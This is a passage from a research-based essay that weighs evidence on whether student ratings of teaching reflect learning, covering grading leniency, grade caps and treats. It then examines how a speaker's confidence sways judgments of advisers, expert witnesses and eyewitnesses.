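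The estimate of zero is still less certain than their title suggests, because it depends on the correction. When they removed two extreme negative results from the 34 studies, the uncorrected average rose to 0.20 and became statistically significant, while the corrected average stayed near zero (−0.05). The evidence seems compatible with a true average anywhere from zero to 0.2. At 0.2, the higher-rated of two teachers would have the higher-scoring section 56% of the time.

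Results also vary widely among the larger studies. One with 119 sections of macroeconomics found a correlation of −0.26, and one with 75 sections of introductory mathematics found 0.29. A gap that wide between studies of that size is unlikely to be due to chance. Students may learn more from highly rated teachers in some courses and less in others, so a department can't assume that the overall average applies to its own teachers.

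The results also differ with who did the research. Uttl, Cnudde and White (2019), in *Conflict of interest explains the size of student evaluation of teaching*, checked the same 97 studies for conflicts of interest. The average correlation was 0.57 in the 15 studies that had an author with ties to an organisation that sold rating forms, and 0.06 in the 43 studies without an identifiable conflict of interest.

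Commercial interests may not have caused the high correlations. Those 15 studies averaged 11 sections, compared with 21 for the whole set, and all appeared before 1981, when studies were usually small. The average correlation was 0.31 in studies from before 1981 and 0.06 in later ones. The companies' questionnaires may also have been better than those other researchers used. But Cohen's figure of 0.43 drew on this early literature, and later researchers have not reproduced it.

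### The case for ratings

Herbert Marsh, who designed a well-known rating form and founded a company to distribute it, wrote in 2007 that multisection studies provide perhaps the strongest support for the validity of ratings. He has long argued that teaching has several dimensions, such as organisation, enthusiasm and rapport, and that universities should look at these separately and use ratings alongside other evidence. His reanalysis, with Ware, of Dr. Fox experiments supports looking at the dimensions separately, since motivated students gave credit for content when they rated it on its own.

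If he is right, ratings of the most relevant dimensions should predict exam results better than an overall score does. A 1989 meta-analysis by Kenneth Feldman seemed to confirm this, with correlations of 0.57 for preparation and organisation and 0.56 for clarity. But Feldman used Cohen's set of studies and also gave small and large studies equal weight. After correcting for small studies, Uttl and colleagues put the two correlations at 0.05 and 0.11. Fewer than 30 studies measured each dimension, so these estimates are imprecise, and the true values could be as high as 0.3.

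Defenders of student ratings can also object that an exam measures only part of what a good teacher does. Some teachers leave their students wanting to study the subject further, and a final exam wouldn't measure that. This is a fair reason to collect ratings, but not to use them as a measure of how much students learned.

A more recent study, *Students' Evaluation of Teaching and Their Academic Achievement* (Sánchez, Gilar-Corbi and colleagues, 2020), found a positive link between ratings and achievement at Ecuador's National Polytechnic School. In the 48 courses with more than one section, the average correlation between ratings and final grades was 0.26, or 0.22 after adjusting for students' earlier grades. Both figures are well above Uttl and colleagues' corrected estimates.

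These courses had between two and ten sections each. With two sections, a correlation can only be 1 or −1, because a straight line always fits two points. The analysis covered 776 students in 158 sections, or about five per section, so each section's averages were also unreliable.

Final grades were also a weak measure of learning, because teachers awarded them themselves and the sections of a course did not always take the same exam. Under Ecuadorian rules, teachers can lose their posts after two consecutive negative evaluations, which gives them a reason to keep students happy. If some did so with easier exams or kinder marking, their students' grades and their own ratings could have risen together without any extra learning. Sánchez and colleagues consider the link too weak to justify relying on ratings for important decisions about staff.

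### Learning that lasts into later courses

Even a perfectly run multisection study measures learning only at the end of the course. A teacher who drills students on likely exam questions will look effective, though the students may forget the material or never understand it. Carrell and West (2010), in *Does Professor Quality Matter?*, therefore followed students into later courses. They used records of 10,534 students at the United States Air Force Academy between 2000 and 2007, where the rules come close to those of an experiment:

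- After placement exams had determined which courses students started with, the registrar assigned them to sections at random. Students could not choose their professors in compulsory courses.
- All sections of a course had the same syllabus and took the same exams at the same time.
- Mathematics professors marked exams jointly. One professor marked question 1 for every student in the course, another marked question 2, and so on. Introductory calculus had no assignments set by individual professors, so nobody could raise their own students' marks.
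- All students then had to take further courses that built on calculus, including physics, statistics and engineering. Even a future humanities student with a bad calculus teacher could not avoid them.

Carrell and West checked the random assignment by comparing real sections with 10,000 simulated ones, and found almost no sign that abler students had ended up with particular professors. They then estimated each calculus professor's value-added, which is the professor's contribution to students' results after allowing for the students' prior ability. They did this for results in the calculus course and for the same students' results in the later courses. In both cases, a professor one standard deviation better than average raised a student's results by about 0.05 standard deviations.

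Finally, they compared these estimates with ratings from 237 calculus sections. The table shows how much a professor's value-added differed, in standard deviations across professors, for each extra point in the average rating.

| What students rated | Value-added in calculus | Value-added in later courses |
|---|---|---|
| Clear, well-organised instruction | +0.51 | −0.46 |
| Instructor's knowledge | +0.56 | −0.44 |
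| Amount learned in the course | +0.59 | −0.47 |
| Course as a whole | +0.49 | −0.39 |

Students of higher-rated professors tended to do better in calculus but worse in later courses. The pattern held even when students rated how much they had learned. The professor whose students did worst in later courses ranked sixth in the ratings and seventh in calculus value-added.

Carrell and West conclude that students reward professors for results in the current course and punish those who produce deep learning. The evidence for the first claim is stronger. Professors' ratings had a rank correlation of 0.36 with their value-added in calculus and −0.31 with their value-added in later courses. These two findings are not independent, because professors who ranked high on one value-added measure tended to rank low on the other (a correlation of −0.68). Even if students had responded only to what they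 learned in calculus, their ratings would still have correlated at about −0.24 with later value-added.

The −0.68 correlation may also exaggerate the conflict between the two kinds of teaching. Carrell and West calculated it from statistically smoothed estimates of each professor's effects, and correlations between such estimates can differ from those between the true effects. Their direct estimate of how the two effects vary together implies a correlation of about −0.15, which is not statistically distinguishable from zero. It is fairly clear, then, that high ratings did not identify the professors who prepared students best for later courses, but less certain that highly rated professors prepared students worse.

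The differences for any one student were small because professors differed little in their effects on students. An extra rating point was associated with later results roughly 0.02 standard deviations lower.

Noise in section results also helps explain why multisection studies tend to find low correlations between ratings and learning. In the calculus sections, random differences among about 20 students and one-off differences between classes affected a section's average result much more than the professor did. Carrell and West's estimates imply that the professor accounted for about 4% of the variance between sections. Even ratings that measured each professor's contribution perfectly would then have correlated with the results of single sections at only √0.04, or 0.2. The 4% is a rough estimate, and the maximum correlation would be higher where teachers differ more. Still, a low correlation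 in a multisection study may partly reflect a noisy measure of learning, though noise alone can't explain a negative correlation.

*Evaluating students' evaluations of professors* (Braga, Paccagnella and Pellizzari, 2014) reports a second study of this kind at Bocconi University in Milan, which had also assigned students to teachers at random. Teachers whose students did better in later courses again received lower ratings. An Italian university has little in common with an American military academy, so the first result is less likely to be a fluke or a product of military education. The Bocconi ratings also varied with the weather, which fits the researchers' view that students partly report how pleasant they found the experience.

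### Does useful difficulty feel like poor teaching?

One explanation for these results is that lasting understanding takes hard, often frustrating work, and students mistake the difficulty for bad teaching. Deslauriers, McCarty and colleagues (2019), in *Measuring actual learning versus feeling of learning*, tested part of this idea in two introductory physics courses at Harvard. In the twelfth week of each course, they randomly split the students into two groups for two lessons. One group had an active class on static equilibrium while the other had a lecture. The groups then swapped methods for a lesson on fluids, so each student experienced both.

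The lecture and the active class covered the same content, and students received identical handouts with sample problems. In the lecture, the instructor solved the problems smoothly while students listened and filled in the answers. In the active class, students first tried each problem in small groups while the instructor walked around and helped. He then gave them the same full solution. Right after each lesson, students reported how much they felt they had learned and took a 12-question test. The instructors had not seen the test, which was written by someone who had not seen the teaching materials.

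The 149 students who completed the study scored 0.46 standard deviations higher on the test after active classes than after lectures, but rated their own learning 0.56 standard deviations lower. They also rated the teaching in the lectures more highly and were more inclined to want all their physics classes taught that way. A university that used these ratings to choose between the two methods would have chosen lectures, the less effective one.

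Why the students felt this way is less clear. Deslauriers and colleagues argue that a smooth lecture feels easy to follow, so students think they have learned it, whereas struggling with a problem makes them aware of what they don't understand. Of the 17 students they interviewed afterwards, 15 found the active classes disjointed compared with the lecture, and 14 described frustration or confusion. None complained about group work itself, which counts against the simpler explanation that students disliked working together.

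Their statistical evidence for this explanation is weaker. Students who agreed that the instructor "was effective at teaching" also felt they had learned more, and once the researchers accounted for this, the teaching method no longer predicted the feeling of learning. They treat agreement with the statement as a measure of how fluent the teaching seemed, and further interviews suggested that students did think of clarity, organisation and flow when they answered. But students answered both questions in the same survey, so liking the lesson in general could have raised both answers through the halo effect. A direct test would have to vary how fluent the teaching is while keeping the amount of active work the same.

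Students may also have rated the active class lower because it was unfamiliar. Their regular course consisted mainly of lectures with some interactive questions, so a fully active class was new to most of them. Deslauriers and colleagues reply that the pure lecture was also a change. In a later course, an instructor spent 20 minutes near the start of the semester explaining why active learning can feel less effective than it is, and over 65% of students said at the end that their view of its effectiveness had improved. There was no comparison group, so their views might have improved without the talk as they got used to the method.

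The Harvard experiment also doesn't fully explain the results at the Air Force Academy. In the Harvard physics classes, the harder method raised scores on an immediate test, though students felt they had learned less. At the Academy, students gave higher ratings to professors who improved results in the current course. Useful difficulty could explain the Academy's results only if it held students back in calculus, or at least didn't help them there, but helped them later. Deslauriers and colleagues did not test their students again, so their experiment doesn't show whether the advantage of active classes grew or faded.

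Teaching to the test fits the Academy's results more directly. Professors there saw the exam before their students took it, so they could concentrate on what it covered. Senior professors and those with more than three years' experience had lower value-added in calculus but higher value-added in later courses. Carrell and West suggest that newer instructors may have stuck closely to the examined material, while experienced ones taught the subject more broadly.

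Carrell and West also offer an explanation that doesn't involve deep learning. Students who got a disappointing calculus grade may have worked harder in later courses to make up for it, while students with a good grade relaxed. Some professors would then get credit for later success that came from their students' reaction to a poor start. Carrell and West say they can only speculate about which explanation is right, because they had no record of what professors did in class or how hard students worked. To decide between the two, a study would need to measure how difficult students found the course, how hard they worked and how well they did in later courses.

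## Do easy grades buy good teaching ratings?

Most teachers, unlike the calculus professors at the Air Force Academy, can raise their own students' marks. Students who receive or expect higher grades give their teachers higher ratings. *Why Good Teaching Evaluations May Reward Bad Teaching* (Stroebe, 2016) cites a review that put the correlation between grades and ratings at 0.21 among students in the same class and 0.31 across class averages.

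Researchers disagree about why higher grades go with higher teaching ratings, though few dispute that they do. One explanation is that students reward lenient grading, meaning higher grades than the work would earn under the usual standard. A teacher could then raise her ratings without teaching better. Another explanation is that good teaching raises both grades and ratings, in which case the link is evidence that ratings reflect teaching quality.

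### Rival explanations

Greenwald and Gillmore (1997), in *Grading Leniency Is a Removable Contaminant of Student Ratings*, compared five explanations:

- Students of good teachers learn more, so they earn higher grades and give higher ratings.
- Students who are keen on studying in general work harder and appreciate teaching more.
- Students who are keen on a particular course do the same in that course.
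- Students credit themselves for good grades and blame the teacher for bad ones.
- Students like teachers who grade leniently and reward them with good ratings.

Only the explanations based on blame and leniency imply that a teacher's grading changes her ratings. To decide among the five, Greenwald and Gillmore used data from the University of Washington, where instructors of 200 or more courses a term had volunteered to use a new rating form. They found four patterns for which the explanations make different predictions.

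Students who expected higher grades gave higher ratings than their classmates did. Ratings depended less on the expected grade than on how it compared with the student's usual grades. Students reported doing more work in courses where they expected lower grades. About 100 instructors added questions about their handwriting, the audibility of their voice and the classroom facilities. Students who expected higher grades rated all three more favourably than their classmates did, although they were rating the same instructor and classroom.

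| Explanation | Higher grades go with higher ratings within a class | Grade relative to the student's usual grade matters more | Grades affect ratings of handwriting, voice and facilities within a class | Courses with higher grades involve less work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Better teaching | No | No | No | No |
| General motivation | Yes | No | No | No |
| Motivation for the course | Yes | Yes | No | No |
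| Credit and blame | Yes | Yes | Yes | No clear prediction |
| Reward for leniency | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Leniency is the only explanation that predicts all four patterns, but its advantage over the others is smaller than the table suggests. A teacher's explanations may suit some students better than others, and those students would then learn more and give higher ratings, so better teaching could account for some of the differences within a class. Students who sit at the front also tend to get better grades, and they can see and hear the instructor better. Neither point explains why students with better grades would also rate the projector more highly.

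In comparisons between courses, expected grades had no detectable link with ratings of handwriting, voice or facilities. Greenwald and Gillmore count this against the motivation explanations, but it counts equally against the leniency explanation. If lenient grading makes students rate everything more favourably, classes with lenient teachers should also give higher ratings on these items. The effect may have been too small to detect in the 66 courses they analysed.

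The workload pattern suggests that some courses give high grades for little work, which is half of the leniency explanation. The other half is that students reward those courses with better ratings, and the pattern can't show this because it doesn't involve ratings.

Herbert Marsh and Lawrence Roche objected that comparing classmates cannot show how lenient teachers differ from strict ones. Greenwald and Gillmore defended their use of these comparisons but agreed that experiments would be the best test.

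### Changing grades without changing the teaching

A few researchers ran such experiments in the 1970s, when most psychology departments had no ethics board to stop them from giving students false grades. Stroebe describes three of these experiments.

In 1972 Holmes gave some introductory psychology students one grade lower than the A or B they had earned and expected. These students rated the instructor significantly worse on 5 of 19 items. Chance alone would produce about one such result in 19, but answers on the same form tend to be correlated, so several false positives can occur together.

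Vasta and Sarmiento (1979) graded one large section of a psychology course more generously than another with similar test scores. The generously graded section gave better ratings on 16 of 18 items about the course and 24 of 32 about the instructor. They calculated that each result had less than a 1% probability of arising by chance. However, this calculation treats the 50 items as independent, and a student who likes the instructor may give higher ratings on all of them. With only two sections, any other difference between the groups could also have produced the result.

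Worthington and Wong (1979) randomly gave students good, satisfactory or poor grades on a practice test, which could have shown whether undeserved high grades raise teaching ratings. But they made so many separate comparisons across 23 rating scales that Stroebe does not trust the few significant results.

Better evidence comes from Wellesley College, a selective women's college. In autumn 2004 it ruled that average grades in introductory and intermediate courses with at least ten students should not exceed 3.33, or a B+. Economics and most science departments already graded below that level, while most humanities and other social science departments had to grade more strictly. *The Effects of an Anti-Grade-Inflation Policy at Wellesley College* (Butcher, McEwan and Weerapana, 2014) compared how grades and ratings changed in the two groups, so changes that affected the whole college equally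 would cancel out.

Average grades in the affected departments fell by 0.17 points relative to the others, or about a sixth of a letter grade. Ratings fell too:

| Outcome in affected departments | Before the cap | Estimated effect of the cap |
|---|---|---|
| Average rating (1 to 4) | 3.41 | −0.11 |
| "Strongly recommend" the professor | 61% | −5 points |
| "Recommend" | 25% | +1 point (not significant) |
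| "Neutral" | 10% | +2 points |
| "Do not recommend" | 5% | +2 points |

For every 100 students, about 18 fewer received an A or A−, but only about 5 fewer strongly recommended the professor, so most students did not punish their professors for the lower grades. The 0.11 drop in ratings is still large compared with other differences at Wellesley. It is about the same as the gap between two otherwise similar professors, one of whom has worked there twelve years longer.

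Nearly all students submitted ratings, because doing so let them see their grades sooner, so a change in who responded can't explain the drop. Some students moved to other departments. Butcher and colleagues found no sign that this changed the mix of entry test scores, and if the students who cared most about grades left, the estimate would be too low. The main uncertainty is whether teaching stayed the same. Professors may have set harder exams to bring their averages down, and students may have disliked the exams as well as the grades. Some students may also have resented the cap itself, and a professor who quietly grades strictly would not face that resentment.

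Studies of two other grading policies had similar results. *The impact of grade ceilings on student grades and course evaluations* (Gorry, 2017) found that a ceiling of 2.8, slightly above a B−, significantly lowered course ratings and led more students to withdraw. *Exploiting a Grading Policy Shift as an Instrument* (Johnson, 2021), a master's report, used suggested caps at Utah State University's business school to isolate grade changes caused by the policy, and found that higher grades went with higher ratings.

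Stroebe gives more weight to data from RateMyProfessors.com, where students rate professors anonymously. Among 6,851 professors, quality ratings correlated at 0.62 with easiness ratings, which the site described partly as getting an A without much work. But the same students supplied both scores, so a halo effect could make a well-liked professor's course seem easier. Wellesley is stronger evidence because the college changed the grades, and Butcher and colleagues could see what happened to ratings afterward.

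Wellesley, Gorry's ceiling and Holmes's experiment all lowered grades, so we have better evidence that strict grading lowers a teacher's ratings than that unusually generous grading raises them. This matters for the theory because students may blame teachers for disappointing grades without feeling grateful for undeserved good ones. It matters less to a teacher deciding how strictly to grade, since leniency gets her better ratings than strictness either way.

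The size of a lenient teacher's advantage is less certain. Greenwald and Gillmore estimated that moving from one standard deviation below the university's average grade to one above would raise an instructor from the 31st percentile of ratings to the 69th. The estimate assumes that grades cause the entire link between grades and ratings, so it is best read as an upper limit. Their proposed correction makes the same assumption. It adjusted ratings for grading and class size, which moved about 10% of courses by more than 30 percentiles. The University of Washington adopted adjustments for relative grades, class size and students' reasons for enrolling. Such a correction removes lenient teachers' unfair advantage, but it also penalises any teacher whose students earned unusually high grades by learning more.

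### Chocolate and cookies

If a disappointing grade can lower ratings, a small treat might raise them. In *Availability of cookies during an academic course session affects evaluation of teaching*, Hessler, Pöpping and colleagues (2018) randomly divided 118 medical students into 20 groups for a session on emergency medicine. Ten groups had free access to 500 grams of chocolate cookies, and ten had none. Two lecturers each taught five groups with cookies and five without, using identical content and materials.

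Students who got cookies gave the teachers a total score of 113.4, compared with 109.2 from the others. The difference was less than 4% of the score, but it amounted to 0.68 standard deviations because students' scores varied little. The students with cookies also rated the course material 10.1, compared with 8.4 from the others, although both groups had the same material. As in the projector result at Washington, something irrelevant to the material changed how good it seemed.

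The trial is small, and students in the same group attended the same session and were presumably in a similar mood, which could make their ratings more alike. If a tenth of the variation in ratings lay between groups, the 112 completed forms would contain about as much information as 77 independent ones. A post on the *Supply Side Liberal* blog points out that Hessler and colleagues did not publish an analysis plan in advance, so they could have chosen the analysis that gave the clearest result. The lecturers could presumably see the cookies too, and may have been more cheerful in those sessions.

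Studies disagree about whether giving students chocolate raises teaching ratings. In a 2007 experiment by Robert Youmans and Benjamin Jee, a stranger gave some students chocolate on the day they filled in their evaluation forms, and those students gave ratings 0.25 points higher on a five-point scale (described in The Daily Northwestern's *Chocolates sweeten up student assessments*, 2007). *Food or Thought?* (Wood, Kiggins and Kickham, 2016) found only a very slight, statistically insignificant effect. The evidence that treats raise ratings is therefore much weaker than the evidence on grades.

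### Do teachers respond by grading more leniently?

Students' preferences give teachers a reason to make courses easier. In *Perceptions and attitudes of medical students towards student evaluation of teaching*, 68.6% of the students surveyed said easier exams were important for a positive evaluation, though 93% said the same of better teaching skills.

Stroebe argues that universities encouraged grade inflation by basing promotions and pay on ratings. In his account, some teachers lower their standards deliberately, while others do so by trial and error. Greenwald and Gillmore describe a new teacher who gets low ratings and decides to spend more time on the basics. This means she has to drop some harder topics. Her students' grades rise and her ratings improve, so she keeps the change, believing she has become a better teacher.

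The finding about relative grades suggests how lenient grading could escalate. If students compare each grade with what they usually get, a lenient teacher has an advantage only until her colleagues become as lenient. She then has to grade even more generously to please students.

The history of American grades only partly fits Stroebe's argument. By his figures, 29% of colleges collected student ratings in 1973, 68% in 1983 and 86% in 1993. Grades had already risen steeply in the 1960s, and they levelled off in the 1970s while ratings were spreading. From the 1980s they rose again, by 0.10 to 0.15 points per decade. Ratings may have contributed to this later rise but can't explain much of the earlier one.

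Grades also varied widely between departments at Wellesley, though all of them used the same rating system. One possible reason, which Butcher and colleagues mention, is that it is harder to show a student why an essay's argument fails than why a mathematics answer is wrong. Small departments also need students. After the cap, enrolments in the affected departments' introductory and intermediate courses fell by nearly a fifth relative to the other departments, and the number of students majoring in those subjects fell by more than a quarter. A department that fears closure therefore has a reason to grade leniently even if nobody collects ratings. When Cornell began publishing median grades in 1996, more students chose leniently graded courses, which accelerated grade inflation.

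Teachers on insecure contracts have the most to lose from bad ratings, so Stroebe's argument implies that they should grade especially leniently. The Wellesley data provide only limited evidence on this. Visiting professors received ratings 0.16 points lower than untenured colleagues on the tenure track, while other teachers outside the tenure track received about the same ratings as those colleagues. If teachers on insecure contracts did grade more leniently, it did not raise their ratings above those of their untenured tenure-track colleagues. To test whether they grade more leniently, a study would need to compare the grades that teachers on secure and insecure contracts give for work of the same quality.

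The cap lowered grades in the affected departments by 0.17 points on average, but by 0.36 for Black students and about 0.3 for students with the lowest entry test scores. Butcher and colleagues suggest that the many As given before the cap had hidden existing gaps in achievement, though they acknowledge that pressure over grades might have widened the gaps.

The recent essay *Will Grade Caps Improve Student Learning?* warns that a university that caps grades on its own may put its students at a disadvantage against those from other universities. Wellesley's students and recent graduates had the same worry. By spring 2006, average grades in the affected departments had risen slightly above the cap again.

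## When is confidence taken for accuracy?

A student has a whole semester to judge a teacher, but people listening to a financial adviser or a witness often have to decide whether to believe what they hear before they can check it. One of the few cues they have is how sure the speaker sounds. Psychologists use the term "confidence heuristic" for the habit of treating a speaker's confidence as a sign of accuracy or knowledge.

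Believing the more confident of two speakers usually works well if both are well calibrated, meaning that their stated confidence matches how often they are right. When a well-calibrated forecaster gives a 70% chance of rain on each of 100 days, it rains on about 70 of them. Listeners go wrong when a speaker sounds more confident than his record warrants.

### The appeal of an overconfident adviser

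In *Intuitive evaluation of likelihood judgment producers*, Price and Stone (2004) had college students compare two fictional financial advisers, who estimated the chance that each of 24 stocks would rise. According to *Cheap talk and credibility* (Sah, Moore and MacCoun, 2013), the advisers always agreed on whether a stock was more likely to rise or fall, and both were right about 18 of the 24. But one was reasonably well calibrated, while the other's estimates were all 15 percentage points closer to certainty. If the moderate adviser gave a stock a 65% chance of rising, the overconfident one gave it 80%.

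Two thirds of the students would rather have hired the overconfident adviser, according to Wake Forest University's *WFU study finds preference for overconfident financial advisors*. His confidence also made them think he knew more. In the third experiment, it affected how many stocks they thought he had predicted correctly, although the two advisers had the same score.

Students could reasonably have come to prefer the overconfident adviser. When a stock rose, his forecast of 80% was closer to the truth than the other adviser's 65%, so he was closer on 18 stocks and further off on only 6. A student who asked which adviser came closer more often would choose him. To see the problem, the student would have to consider the size of the adviser's six errors, as scoring rules for forecasts do. Sah and colleagues add that the students apparently had no money at stake, so they had little reason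 to do this.

### When listeners learn that the adviser was wrong

A rival explanation, the calibration hypothesis, holds that people trust confidence only until they can check it. In two experiments, Tenney, MacCoun and colleagues (2007) gave college students accounts of witnesses' testimony (*Calibration Trumps Confidence as a Basis for Witness Credibility*). Students found a confident witness more credible than a hesitant one when they knew of no errors. Once they learned of an error, the confident witness could lose more credibility than the hesitant one.

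Sah and colleagues suspected that the two accounts describe different situations. In their first experiment, 184 people guessed strangers' weights from head-and-shoulders photographs and could win prizes for accuracy. They then saw an estimate from an adviser who had supposedly seen the whole body, and could revise their guess. Some advisers claimed to be about 95% confident and others about 30%. Participants learned the true weight after each of the first five photographs, and their adviser was either right on all five or wrong on all five.

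Participants later rated their adviser's credibility from 1 to 5. One group in the second experiment got the same free feedback. We calculated the last column below ourselves. It shows how likely each record would be if the adviser's average stated confidence were correct.

| Adviser | Credibility, first experiment | Credibility, second experiment | Chance of this record if the confidence were correct |
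|---|---|---|---|
| 95% confident, right five times | 4.00 | 4.41 | 77% |
| 30% confident, right five times | 3.67 | 4.27 | 0.2% |
| 30% confident, wrong five times | 2.84 | 2.98 | 17% |
| 95% confident, wrong five times | 2.23 | 2.39 | About 1 in 3 million |

Accuracy mattered most to participants, and overconfidence made errors look worse. The confident adviser who was always wrong deservedly got the lowest ratings. But an adviser who was right five times in a row while claiming 30% confidence was also badly calibrated, and he scored almost as well as the confident adviser who was always right, so participants didn't penalize poor calibration in general.

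In the second experiment, with 377 people, Sah and colleagues varied how easily participants could check the adviser. They measured the adviser's influence by how far participants moved from their first guess toward the advice, as a share of the distance between the two.

| Feedback on the adviser's accuracy | Influence of confident advisers | Influence of unconfident advisers |
|---|---|---|
| Free | 0.72 | 0.63 (difference not significant) |
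| None | 0.93 | 0.60 |
| Available for one lottery ticket | 0.77 | 0.54 |

Without feedback, confident advisers had far more influence than less confident ones, and inaccurate advisers had as much influence as accurate ones. Participants did have some doubts, rating a confident, accurate adviser's credibility at only 3.54 without feedback, compared with 4.41 with it. But they followed his advice about as closely in both cases, so the doubts they expressed did not protect them.

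When participants had to pay for feedback, 53% of those with an unconfident adviser paid to check him at least once, compared with 35% of those with a confident one. An adviser's confidence therefore made participants less likely to discover that he was bluffing. Refusing to pay may have been sensible, since feedback cost a ticket, half the most that anyone could earn on a photograph, and came too late to help with the current guess. Participants who never paid were still swayed much more by a confident adviser (0.83) than by an unconfident one (0.42), while those who paid followed both equally. Participants chose whether to pay, so those who paid may simply have been more careful people.

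Stanciu and Fiser (2022), in *Do humans recalibrate the confidence of advisers*, tested whether people correct for an adviser's habitual over- or underconfidence, which is harder than judging advisers who are always right or always wrong. Sixty people watched two fictional players perform a guessing game over 120 rounds, with the correct answer shown after each. In the main conditions the players were right equally often, but one of them consistently overstated or understated his confidence. Participants then placed bets using only the players' conflicting advice. The best strategy was to adjust for each player's habit, for example by ignoring an overconfident player's lead in confidence if it was under 15 percentage points. Participants' choices did not fit this strategy, but they did give more weight to confidence from a well-calibrated player, so they had noticed something about the players'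 reliability without correcting for it precisely.

Listeners also differ in how they interpret confidence. Palmeira and Heath (2025), in *When less confident forecasts signal more expertise*, gave people the Cognitive Reflection Test, whose questions have obvious but wrong answers. Low scorers took high confidence as a sign of expertise, while high scorers tended to take it as a sign of incompetence and thought moderately confident forecasters were more expert, unless the situation seemed highly predictable. Forecasters also seemed more expert when their confidence varied from one prediction to the next. This is a reasonable inference, because someone equally sure about everything may not be able to tell easy questions from hard ones.

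Thoughtful people do not necessarily see through overconfidence. Price and Stone's third experiment suggested that people with a high "need for cognition", meaning that they enjoy thinking hard, preferred the overconfident adviser more strongly. Enjoying thought is a different trait from resisting an obvious but wrong answer, and only the latter seems to help people see through overconfidence.

### Expert witnesses

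Jurors can seldom check an expert's past record, so Sah and colleagues' results suggest that the most confident expert would persuade them most. Cramer, Brodsky and DeCoster (2009), in *Expert Witness Confidence and Juror Personality*, found otherwise. They filmed actors as a prosecution expert at a sentencing hearing, who testified that a convicted murderer was likely to be violent again. There were three versions:

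- In the low-confidence version, the expert's voice shook, he stumbled over his words and he asked the lawyer to repeat questions.
- In the medium version, he spoke steadily at a moderate pace and said he was "reasonably certain".
- In the high-confidence version, he said he was "certain", spoke loudly and fast, and leaned forward.

Each of 299 students watched one version. They rated the medium-confidence expert the most credible, well above the low-confidence expert and modestly above the high-confidence one. We estimate from the published statistics that the gap between medium and high was about 0.35 standard deviations.

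The students rated the medium and high experts as about equally confident, so this result doesn't show that an expert can seem too confident. The high expert scored lower than the medium expert on likability and trustworthiness, but not on knowledge. Students may have disliked the loud, fast delivery, or distrusted an expert who admitted no doubt. The experiment changed delivery and wording together, so we can't tell which mattered.

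The more credible students found the expert, the more willing they were to recommend a death sentence. Credibility and a few background factors, such as support for the death penalty, together explained 53% of the variation in their recommendations. The link may run partly the other way, since a student who already favoured execution had a reason to believe the expert. The students could not tell from the testimony whether the prediction was correct.

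Cramer and colleagues suggest that trial consultants use their list of behaviours to prepare expert witnesses. If every expert learned these behaviours, jurors could infer little from them about the strength of the evidence, just as length stopped indicating quality when Ben's students began to pad their essays.

### Eyewitnesses

In *The Relationship Between Eyewitness Confidence and Identification Accuracy*, Wixted and Wells (2017) explain why American courts came to distrust confident eyewitnesses. DNA tests had overturned 349 wrongful convictions since 1989, and mistaken identification had contributed to more than 70% of them. In all of these misidentification cases that the researcher Garrett examined, the witness was highly confident at trial. Some courts therefore advise jurors to give confidence little weight, and in 2005 the Georgia Supreme Court told trial judges to stop inviting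 jurors to consider it.

Wixted and Wells think these courts drew the wrong lesson, because most of the mistaken witnesses had been unsure when they first identified the suspect. Jennifer Thompson, who had been raped, hesitated over a set of photographs for nearly five minutes before choosing Ronald Cotton with the words "I think this is the guy". The police then confirmed her choice, and her confidence grew. By the trial in 1985 she was sure, and Cotton spent more than ten years in prison before DNA evidence cleared him.

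Wixted and Wells argue that confidence is a good guide to accuracy when the police test a witness's memory properly. The suspect should appear among at least five other people who look similar and are known to be innocent, so that a witness who guesses will usually pick one of them. The officer running the lineup must not influence the choice. The witness should state her confidence immediately, before anyone comments on her choice, and only the first test counts. They conclude from staged crimes and police field studies that adult witnesses who are highly confident under these conditions are very rarely wrong.

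A plausible reason is that an innocent person who resembles the culprit usually matches the witness's memory less well than the culprit would, so a witness who picks the wrong person tends to be less sure. A study of real investigations found the same pattern. Wixted and others examined 348 photo lineups run by the Houston police in 2013, and more confident first identifications were more accurate, according to KPBS, a public broadcaster in San Diego. Accuracy is harder to establish in real cases than in staged ones because nobody knows for certain whether the suspect is guilty.

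The American Psychological Association had told a court in 2014 that the correlation between confidence and accuracy generally falls between about 0 and 0.29. Such a low correlation can hide how reliable confident witnesses are, as an invented example shows:

| Witnesses (invented figures) | Right | Wrong | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 180 confident | 171 | 9 | 95% |
| 20 unsure | 14 | 6 | 70% |

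The correlation between confidence and accuracy here is only 0.28, because nearly everyone is both confident and right. A juror who ignored confidence because of this low correlation would treat an identification with a 5% risk of error the same as one with a 30% risk.

This arithmetic can't explain all the pessimistic findings. The Association also cited a study in which up to 40% of the witnesses who picked someone were mistaken, despite claiming 90% to 100% confidence. Wixted and Wells reply that such warnings don't distinguish good procedures from bad ones, or a witness's first statement from later ones. They accept that even a highly confident identification is unreliable if the lineup was unfair, and that their conclusion doesn't yet apply in places that haven't reformed their procedures.

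The remaining disagreement is about lineups that follow only some of the rules. Mickes, Clark and Gronlund (2017) warn against reading Wixted and Wells as saying that confidence is informative only under ideal conditions. Another commentary, by Elizabeth Loftus and Rachel Greenspan, found that police use some of the recommended procedures more consistently than others, and asked how courts should interpret cases where police followed only some of them (summarised on the Association for Psychological Science's page on *The Relationship Between Eyewitness Confidence and Identification Accuracy*).

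Confidence is a fair cue to accuracy when both come from the same source and the speaker has had no other reason to sound more confident. A witness at a first, properly run lineup has little to base her confidence on except her memory. By the time of the trial, a police officer may have told her she chose correctly. An expert witness has often prepared with the lawyers who called him, and has a professional interest in seeming competent. Jurors see both witnesses only in court, when their confidence is least informative.

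### Pundits and advisers who compete for clients

Public forecasters, like expert witnesses, have careers that depend on impressing an audience. For *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), the best-known study of their accuracy, Philip Tetlock spent nearly two decades collecting more than 80,000 probability estimates from 284 people who made a living by commenting or advising on politics and economics. On average they did little better than guessing and worse than simple statistical rules. The experts the media consulted most tended to be more overconfident than their less prominent colleagues. Producers may prefer guests who sound sure, or fame may make people surer of themselves, and we can't tell which from the correlation alone.

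Experiments on advisers who compete for clients suggest that the clients are partly to blame for overconfidence. Van Zant (2021), in *Strategically Overconfident (To a Fault)*, describes work by Radzevick and Moore (2011), who rewarded advisers for persuading clients to hire them. The clients rewarded confidence and did not penalise errors enough, so Radzevick and Moore concluded that such customers are "getting what they paid for".

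If overconfidence is a response to what clients want, advisers should become more modest when clients start to punish it. Van Zant tested this with 216 online workers who predicted whether ten stocks would end above or below a given price. Some predicted privately, while others acted as advisers and showed their confidence to a supposed client, who then decided whether to pay for each prediction. Advisers earned a raffle ticket each time the client paid.

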